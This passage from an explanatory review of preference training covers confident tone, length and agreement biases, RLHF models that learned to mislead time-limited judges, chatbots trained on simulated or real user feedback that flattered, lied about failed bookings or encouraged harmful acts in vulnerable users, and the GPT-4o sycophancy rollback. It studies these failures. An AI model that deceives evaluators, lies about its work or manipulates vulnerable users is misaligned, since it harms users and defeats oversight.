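| 16 | 1.25 | 0.62 | −1.25 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 1.66 | 0.83 | −1.66 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.15 | −2.29 | 0.37 |

Choosing by rating is still worthwhile when the harm is mild, but when each point of confidence lowers value by two points, every increase in the number of answers makes the result worse. In the last column, where the harm is 0.4 times the square of the distance from an average tone, value rises and then falls, as is typical of overoptimization. A slightly firmer tone does little harm, so the gain in quality outweighs it at first. With 1,000 answers to choose from, the tone is so extreme that the harm cancels most of that gain. Ratings rise in all these cases, as the reward models' scores did in Wu's best-of-n test. Weakening the KL penalty in reinforcement learning has much the same effect as generating more answers.

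Skalse and colleagues proved a more general theorem in 2022. According to a summary in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing habits in research papers, raising a proxy always risks lowering the true reward, except in trivial cases. This is a good reason not to optimize without limit. But the theorem covers every possible model, including very strange ones that a KL penalty would discourage, so it doesn't predict what ordinary training will do.

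### How a confident tone hides errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, used two groups of crowdworkers to find out which faults raters care about. One group scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. The other checked the same 900 answers for ten kinds of error. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some by language models and some by people. A regression then estimated how much each error lowered the overall score:

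| Error | Drop in overall score |
|---|---|
| Refusing a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Wrong format or length | 0.76 |
| Irrelevant content | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.53 |
| Factual error | 0.35 |
| Misrepresenting information in the request | 0.21 |

The wrong format lowered an answer's score more than twice as much as a factual error did. The other four kinds of error, including harmful content, had no measurable effect, but they were too rare for this to be strong evidence.

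Hosking and colleagues tested raters' attention by mixing in answers that belonged to a different question. Raters scored these lower than the proper answers over 97% of the time, so carelessness is not the explanation. The estimate for factual errors may still be somewhat low, because raters agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, and a regression tends to understate the effect of anything measured badly.

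Raters also marked the misplaced answers as less factual, although a true statement stays true when it appears under the wrong question. Their low opinion of the whole answer probably affected how they judged its facts.

In a second experiment, hidden instructions told the models to write in a particular tone, such as cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers checked the answers for errors again, and Hosking and colleagues checked some of them too. Leaving out refusals, they found factual errors at these rates:

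| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, but the researchers found the most errors in those answers. A reward model trained on the crowdworkers' checks would learn to treat an assertive tone as a sign of accuracy.

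The researchers' own column isn't fully reliable either. Judging by its percentages, they checked only 50 to 60 answers in each tone, so the difference between ordinary and assertive answers is about two answers. They also knew what they were testing for. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they had less room for errors. But small samples can't easily explain why the researchers found errors in 25% of assertive answers and crowdworkers found them in 2%.

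Overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, close to the 0.71 between ratings and confidence in the best-of-16 example. This similarity doesn't show that the example is realistic, because some of the measured correlation must come from good answers sounding more assertive because they are good, and the instructions made tone vary more than it normally would.

Hosking and colleagues also looked at whether training affects assertiveness. Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, which was tuned with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B when raters gave the two similar quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF raises assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because different companies built the models from different starting points, and Command had also learned from preference scores, though without reinforcement learning. A better test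 would be to tune the same starting model with each method.

### Length and formatting

Length is the best-studied feature that raters like. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues attributed much of the measured gain from preference training to longer answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Eisenstein and colleagues later found that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data.

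Newer measurements confirm the preference, but its size varies by dataset. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly raters' choices favour various traits. Verbosity scored 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in votes from a public site where users compare chatbots. Bold and italic text scored 0.17 in MultiPref but only 0.01 in PRISM. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) calls the length bias in its data "consistent but modest" and found that length alone could not separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Hosking and colleagues found that raters liked longer answers only until the answers became repetitive.

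Raters are sometimes right to prefer a longer answer. A longer recipe, for example, may include the oven temperature that a shorter one omits. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that two methods of making reward models less sensitive to length also made them worse at predicting people's choices. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

Reward models can also exaggerate raters' biases. *BiasReducer* (2026) built a test from real votes in which people chose the shorter or less heavily formatted answer. A reward model that fails this test has treated the raters' tendency to prefer longer or more heavily formatted answers as a rule, although the raters did not always follow it.

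Removing one bias can strengthen another. Suppose the ratings in the best-of-16 example also include a shared preference for length that varies as much as quality and confidence do. The winner then gains 1.02 each in quality, confidence and length. If the developer removes the length bias completely, the gains in quality and confidence both rise to 1.25. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns of this effect and predicts that correcting for length will push models towards sycophancy and expressed confidence. In the experiments reported in *BA-DPO* (2026), correcting for length left a second bias in place, which a developer who measured only length would miss.

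### Did raters teach models to write "delve"?

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, readers noticed that language models overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". One popular explanation is that many raters live in the Global South and speak dialects of English in which these words are more common.

Tom Juzek and Zina Ward ran two experiments on raters' word preferences. For *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they asked 201 people in India to choose between scientific abstracts with and without the overused words. Participants seemed to dislike abstracts that contained "delve", the opposite of what the dialect explanation predicts.

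For the second experiment, Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, one from before preference training and one from after. Both continued 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The later version used the verb "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 for the earlier one. Juzek and Ward then made 30 pairs of abstracts of about 100 words each, one with many of the words that the later version used more often and one with few. They left out "delve" and other well-known examples. The 400 participants came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, 90% of them from Africa.

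After excluding people who rushed or failed attention checks, Juzek and Ward had 4,039 ratings. Participants preferred the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time. A simple test makes this highly significant, but it treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. A second analysis allowed for this and gave the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That is only one and a half standard errors above 50%, so chance could explain the result. (Juzek and Ward report the second analysis as significant too, but their test compares 52.4% with zero.)

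Even if the preference is real, it seems too small to explain the overuse on its own. At the ideal end point of training with β = 0.1, a 52.4% preference would make the word-heavy abstract 2.6 times as likely as its rival, if both started equally likely, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. The optimization may have been much stronger, or other parts of Llama's training may have contributed. The word with the largest increase, "nuanced", also fits this explanation badly, because participants chose the word-heavy abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained that word.

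Neither experiment included British or American raters for comparison, so we can't tell from them whether dialect matters. Juzek and Ward say that nobody has substantiated the dialect explanation. They suggest that raters' youth might matter, since most of the overused words were already becoming more common, or that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as signs of quality. If skimming is the cause, hiring British or American raters would not help unless they read more carefully.

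### Do raters prefer answers that agree with the user?

Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or needs to hear an objection. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. This preference for agreement became the standard explanation of sycophancy in language models.

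Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. At the ideal end point of training, with r for an answer's reward and β for the strength of the KL penalty,

odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average e^(r/β) of agreeing answers) / (average e^(r/β) of correcting answers)

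Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time and raters prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons. Every answer that agrees with the belief then gets a reward about 0.2 higher than every answer that corrects it. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreeing increase 7.4 times, and the model agrees 65% of the time. A model that initially agrees only 1% of the time reaches 7%, so good knowledge before RLHF protects the model considerably.

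This may not happen even if most raters prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues proved that, when the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, the average reward depends on the average log-odds of those choices. Suppose an agreeing answer wins 55% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but in the tenth the correction is so good that 95% of raters choose it. The average log-odds are then (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 = −0.11, so correcting answers get the higher average reward. Under a weak KL penalty, though, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the result, because the formula averages exponentials of the rewards.

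Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that went along with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored them all. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, which were the majority.

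This experiment shows that reward models often favour false agreement, but it doesn't show that raters caused this. A reward model might prefer the wrong answer to a trivia question because it can't identify the right one. The answers were also written to instructions, which could have changed more than whether the answers agreed.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked at the ratings directly. An AI grader judged whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer went along with it. The grader's verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate matched those of a majority of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items. The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out ties:

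| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | More agreeable answer won, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website. Community Alignment comes from raters in five countries and was designed to capture a range of values.

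Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that raters' general preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. When users made a valid factual claim, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14 to 15 percentage points in HH and Chatbot Arena. When users made an invalid claim about morality or relationships, the margin was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 in HH and −2 in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena raters therefore seem to reward agreement with invalid claims on some subjects, while Community Alignment raters slightly penalize it.

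This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that people like flattery and therefore teach it. But a weak preference in the data can still have a strong effect on a model. If a reward model learned that agreement wins 59% of the time, whether or not the user is right, the ideal formula with β = 0.1 would turn an even split between agreeing and disagreeing answers into 97 to 3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that raters who reward agreement with valid claims could teach a reward model to favour agreement in general. The model would then learn to flatter from mostly correct ratings.

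### Biases that reverse between datasets

Studies that look for a known bias can miss one nobody thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned the text of each answer into a list of numbers and trained a small network called a sparse autoencoder to explain the difference between two answers with a few of 32 features. A language model then described each feature in words. A regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred when the two answers were equally long.

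Some of the results support Hosking and colleagues. In the HH dataset, answers that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question were 14 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on these ratings may learn to avoid all uncertainty, even though the raters only wanted it to help where it could. In Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 percentage points.

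Other preferences changed direction between datasets. Jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH. Reddit users liked definitive answers, while PRISM's raters, who often discussed subjects such as abortion and religion, disliked definitive opinions. Much of what looks like human bias may therefore come from who is rating, what they discuss and what the instructions ask for. If so, developers have more room to improve the ratings than Yudkowsky's argument implies. Mixing datasets would not reliably do this, because opposite biases cancel only if they are equally strong and apply to the same kinds of prompt.

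Raters can also favour or reject a feature for reasons unrelated to what it describes. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although most of the raters were politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read some of the conversations and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model could still learn to score such answers lower when sustainability is relevant, for example when a user asks how to insulate a house.

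Raters in Chatbot Arena disliked refusals, which lowered the win rate by 31 points, the largest effect of any feature. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no loss in its other abilities. Random guessing would score 25% on that test.

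### Would maximizing the ratings be fatal?

The repair to the Chatbot Arena data suggests an answer to Yudkowsky. If raters' errors are regular and can be described briefly, a developer who recognizes them can correct for them. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their method was unlikely to detect correctness. The method can detect that raters dislike refusals, but it would probably not detect that they believe a false claim about a drug. A developer who believes the claim too will mistake the error for good data.

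Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, gave a broader reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He accepts that the first attempt to align a dangerously capable system must succeed, but expects researchers to learn a great deal from experiments and failures before then. The studies of tone, length and agreement are examples of such learning. Yudkowsky anticipates this reply in his list, arguing that many problems will not appear until systems are too capable to test safely. Raters who have learned to distrust a confident tone may still be unable to judge a plan whose consequences nobody understands.

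Yudkowsky's conclusion also assumes an AI that perfectly learns and perfectly maximizes what raters reward. Elsewhere in the same list, he argues that training does not reliably give an AI the goal it was trained on, so point 20 is best read as a claim that learning from ratings would be unsafe even if it worked perfectly. The studies of present models support the claim that raters make predictable errors and that optimization can amplify those errors. They do not test whether the result would be fatal, because they measure only faults that an attentive reader can see in the text.

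How close training comes to perfect maximization depends heavily on the method. Picking the best of 16 answers can make an answer at most 16 times as likely as before, so a disastrous plan that the model would write once in a billion attempts stays extremely rare. Reinforcement learning has a much looser limit. If training fully optimizes its objective, an answer can become up to e^(R/β) times as likely, where R is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards and β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With R = 2 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 485 million.

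## Do models trained on cheap feedback learn to flatter or mislead?

Mistakes that have become difficult to see are harder to guard against than padding or a needlessly confident tone, which a careful reader can spot. A model can win more approval by getting more answers right or by making its wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these happens when people judge the answers under time limits.

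### Wrong answers that became more convincing

The reading questions in this experiment came from QuALITY, a dataset with passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For each question, the model had to choose one of two possible answers and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 tests per problem. Both datasets include the right answers, so Wen and colleagues could tell when people's verdicts were wrong.

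They used PPO to train two open models, each with 7 billion parameters. For the reading questions, they tried a task-specific reward model, trained on people's judgements of arguments about such questions, and a general one, trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward matched people's verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as those verdicts matched each other (0.63).

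Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They could consult the passage but had only three minutes per answer, and reading the whole passage would take about 15. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Everyone in both groups had passed a trial round and was paid more for correct verdicts. They were better screened and had clearer incentives than many of the raters who work under vendors' time targets.

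| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved their output more often. The last row covers only questions that a model got wrong both before and after training. False approvals rose by 24.1 points with the task-specific reward and by 18.3 points for programs, the two figures in the paper's abstract.

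For programs, approval rose by 14.3 points and wrong verdicts by 14.4, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to programs that didn't work. With the task-specific reward, wrong verdicts rose much more than approval did, so people also rejected more correct answers. They ended up judging fewer than half of the answers correctly, although this counts "I'm not sure" as a rejection.

Less effort can't explain the decline in the judges' accuracy. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions from both versions of the model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). Depending on the setting, between 71% and 90% of the judges made more mistakes when evaluating the trained model than the original.

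People's written explanations for their verdicts show what fooled them. In one case, the trained model invented quotations full of economic statistics to support a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and the judge cited the statistics as proof. The original model's arguments were easier to dismiss because they sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so people relied on tests instead of reading the code. One program passed all four tests that its judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

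Simple arithmetic shows why persuasion can pay better than accuracy:

approval = share right × approval of right answers + share wrong × approval of wrong answers

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 70% of the right ones and 41% of the wrong ones, for an overall approval rate of 55.5%. If the wrong answers become convincing enough for raters to approve 65% of them, overall approval rises by 12 points. To gain those 12 points through accuracy alone, the model would have to be right 91% of the time. Accuracy raises approval less when raters are worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

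Wen and colleagues also trained models with rewards for answers that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and false approvals rose much less. This suggests that the other models learned to persuade from the flawed rewards. The comparison is weaker evidence for the reading questions, because the reward for correctness did not depend on the model's argument, so training did not encourage better arguments.

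### The story that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the experiment's code, which they reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. In both reading settings, the reward model received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the story, so it could not tell a real quotation from an invented one.

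The model in training did see the story, but the code cut it to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened text, and it judged that the text lacked the information needed to answer about 86% to 88% of questions. On those questions, the model could only guess, and could improve its score only by defending its guess more persuasively. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, each trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions.

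Readers of the original paper could not easily have known this. Its appendix leaves the story out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the trained model's inputs, even though the trained model saw the beginning of the story. The paper does not mention the cuts.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts, and told the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

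To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but again withheld the story from the reward model and shortened it for the model in training. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from the full text. In the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but this time it did not. Either the newer model or the new instructions had removed that effect, and they did not test the two separately.

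They also did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether the repaired model's remaining mistakes would fool people. Nor did they retrain with the task-specific reward or on the programming task, the two setups that produced the figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points. The task-specific reward model was also missing the story. In the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

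Wen and colleagues replied in a version posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025. They described the experiment as a "model organism", a simplified case built to study a problem, and said the reward models' flaws were part of the design. They had left out the story to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They added that popular training software often cuts long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on full ones. They still called the deception unintended, because they had never asked for it or directly rewarded it, but accepted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended.

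The reply is partly convincing about the reward model, since a person with three minutes can't read the whole story. But a person can search it for a quotation, which the reward model could not do. The reply is weaker on the cuts to the trained model's text, which don't imitate any limitation of human raters. The original paper also described its training as standard practice and contrasted it with studies whose rewards were designed to be exploited.

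The bugs don't change the finding that people approved many more wrong answers after training. The experiment therefore shows that training can make mistakes more persuasive when the reward can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones and the model often can't find the right one. It doesn't show that ordinary RLHF does this, or how large the effect would be. The programming result is stronger evidence than the reading results, because most of the programming problems were complete and passing two easy tests is a real but weak check of correctness.

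Neither group tested the situation most like cheap rating, in which the model sees the whole text and the rater checks only part of it. Chandna and colleagues gave the story back to both models at once. A model that has the right answer may convince raters more easily by giving it, but their experiment doesn't show whether the model would still bluff when unsure.

### Why users' approval differs from raters' judgements

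Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They note that this has already happened in a real product through user feedback, but argue that feedback from paid raters differs in important ways.

A paid rater usually judges an answer to someone else's question, with instructions about what to check. A user judges the answer to a question they asked themselves, often because they did not know the answer, and usually rates it before acting on it. Someone who asks whether a rash is dangerous can say at once whether the reply was reassuring, but may not learn for weeks whether it was right.

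The model also has more information about a user than about a rater. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average. But it can adapt to a particular user, based on the conversation and any stored profile.

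A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a harmful answer raises the rating by g among 2% of users and lowers it by l among the other 98%. A model that can't tell the groups apart gains from the harmful answer only if

0.02 × g > 0.98 × l, or g > 49 × l

A model that can recognize the 2% can give the harmful answer to them alone, and gains whenever g is above zero. The other 98% of ratings then do nothing to discourage it. (Some paid raters hold their own conversations with the model, as Anthropic's did for the HH dataset, and a model could adapt to them in the same way.)

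Existing preference data offers some evidence that users and raters judge differently. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who found that Chatbot Arena's users rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims more than paid raters did, also split the data by how much was at stake. Among Chatbot Arena's users, the margin by which more agreeable answers won rose from 7.8 points when stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high. Among HH's crowdworkers, it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. Users may want reassurance most when a decision matters to them, while raters with nothing at stake may find it easier to be critical. But the datasets contain different questions, and answers from different models, so this comparison can't prove that the rater's role caused the difference.

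### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues studied what a model learns from users who sometimes reward bad answers. Testing this on real people would have been expensive and ethically difficult, so they used language models to simulate the users. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, talk to the simulated users, who rated each conversation. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which can learn from ratings of single answers, to train the model on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. They repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

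They built four kinds of conversation:

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in to it | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a trip, but the booking tool fails out of sight | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
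| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| A user asks a politically loaded question | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training, although its earlier safety training had discouraged most of them. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

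In the first experiments, harmful answers could win over every simulated user, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy conversations so that only some users rewarded encouragement. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to encourage them and give the others appropriate advice, as the calculation above would predict. In this version, the text the model saw described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without such explicit labels, as long as something else distinguished the two groups.

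Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored the same on them as before training. Those tests contain few, if any, of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, this reduced harmful advice in the therapy conversations only slightly, but it improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. The second was to have GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

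A later experiment suggests that these results depend heavily on the details. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted three of the four situations and trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful answers. The researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the rest, then calculated the rank correlation between this gap and model size. A correlation of 1 would mean that the larger of any two models always had the larger gap, and −1 would mean that it always had the smaller one.

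In the therapy conversations the correlation was −0.84, so larger models were usually less harmful. They could earn high ratings with safe answers, for example by being warm and personal. The correlation was +0.81 in the conversations about trying something harmful and +0.72 in the political ones. Eshuijs and colleagues attribute the reversal to features such as the therapist role and whether the model must infer a user's vulnerability from how the user writes. In one example, a trained model told an aspiring fashion model that she would be "a fool not to try" smoking to stay thin.

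The training method also affected the results. Williams and colleagues picked the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations in each round, so a single unusual piece of bad advice could enter the training data if it was rated highly. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compared five answers to the same prompt. This method can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model already produces such answers fairly often, so the model's existing safety training protects it more.

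Neither study involved real users, and simulated users may be easier to please. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that people were less sycophantic than the chatbot they talked to, while language models playing users were more sycophantic than it was. A simulated user who defers to the chatbot may also reward bad advice more readily than a person would. But *PRISM-X* studied what users wrote, not how they rated answers, so its finding is only a reason for caution. Williams and colleagues argue that their results matter as long as a small minority of real users sometimes reward harmful answers, which seems likely.

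### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta has published an experiment with real users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one, often in emotional conversations or as a friendly way to end a chat. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The three versions of the chatbot differed only in the weight on hearts:

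| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from real users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

(The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout.)

The chatbot became more cheerful, and at the highest weight it started saying goodbye for no reason. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, because people often gave one at the end of a conversation. The model learned to say goodbye instead of having the good conversation that usually came first. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

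The 28% increase amounts to only 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The smaller increase may be due to chance, because the researchers' test treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many. They did not measure whether the chatbot agreed with more false claims or gave worse advice, so the experiment shows a change in personality and a loss of measured helpfulness but does not establish sycophancy.

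The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to offset these low scores.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing to ChatGPT on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours.

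One of the update's several changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Others included fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. OpenAI tested the changes separately before combining them, and each looked beneficial.

OpenAI's standard evaluations of the combined model also generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. But none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not explicitly identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

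The user test was poorly suited to catching this fault. It relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward had already trained the model to earn good thumbs ratings. If users rate flattery highly, they will do so in both the training data and the test, so a good result can't rule out flattery.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed and that together they made the model more sycophantic. It believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, was more definite, saying that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

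A new signal could make training favour flattery if it is given enough weight, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI has not said what weights it used.

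OpenAI also reported no comparison with the same update trained without the thumbs signal, which would show how much that signal contributed. Memory is another possible cause. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that putting a matching user profile directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with no further training. The incident is therefore good evidence that a developer can miss sycophancy because users approve of it, and weaker evidence that training on thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy.

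OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each release, give more weight to its expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The shorter account also included a promise to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight in feedback. This might help with advice that pleases people now and harms them later. However, in Meta's experiment, Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week, and training on hearts still produced needless goodbyes. Measuring return visits directly wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either, because people may come back to a chatbot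 that flatters them.

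## Can consensus labels and statistical correction repair the data?

Developers who can't afford better raters can still try to get better labels from the ones they have. The simplest way is to show the same preference pair to several people and record the majority's choice as a consensus label.

Suppose that each rater picks the better answer 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. The majority of three raters is then right 78.4% of the time, because all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and exactly two are right in 44.1% (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). Five raters reach 83.7% and nine reach 90.1%. Adding only a second rater leaves accuracy at 70%, because the developer has to choose at random whenever the two disagree. Voting lowers accuracy if each rater is wrong more often than right. For example, if each is right 40% of the time, the majority of five is right only 31.7% of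 the time.

Whether raters make their errors independently matters more than how many raters there are. Suppose that on 20% of pairs every rater prefers the worse answer because it sounds so confident. A rater who is right 70% of the time overall must then be right on 87.5% of the other pairs.

| Raters per pair | Majority is right, independent mistakes | Majority is right, everyone fooled on 20% of pairs |
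|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 79.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80.0% |

The developer may not notice the cap, because agreement looks better when raters share mistakes. Two raters agree on 58% of pairs in the first case and 82.5% in the second, although each is equally accurate in both. Voting reduces the number of wrong labels, but the share of them that favour confident answers rises from two-thirds with one rater per pair to 94% with five.

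### More labels per pair, or more pairs?

Money spent on a second opinion could have bought a label for a new pair. By the formula for random errors, a label with noise rate e carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one. With a budget of 3,000 ratings from independent raters who are 70% accurate, the choice looks like this:

| Purchase | Noise rate after voting | Equivalent number of clean labels |
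|---|---|---|
| 3,000 pairs, one rating each | 30% | 480 |
| 1,000 pairs, majority of three | 21.6% | 323 |
| 600 pairs, majority of five | 16.3% | 272 |

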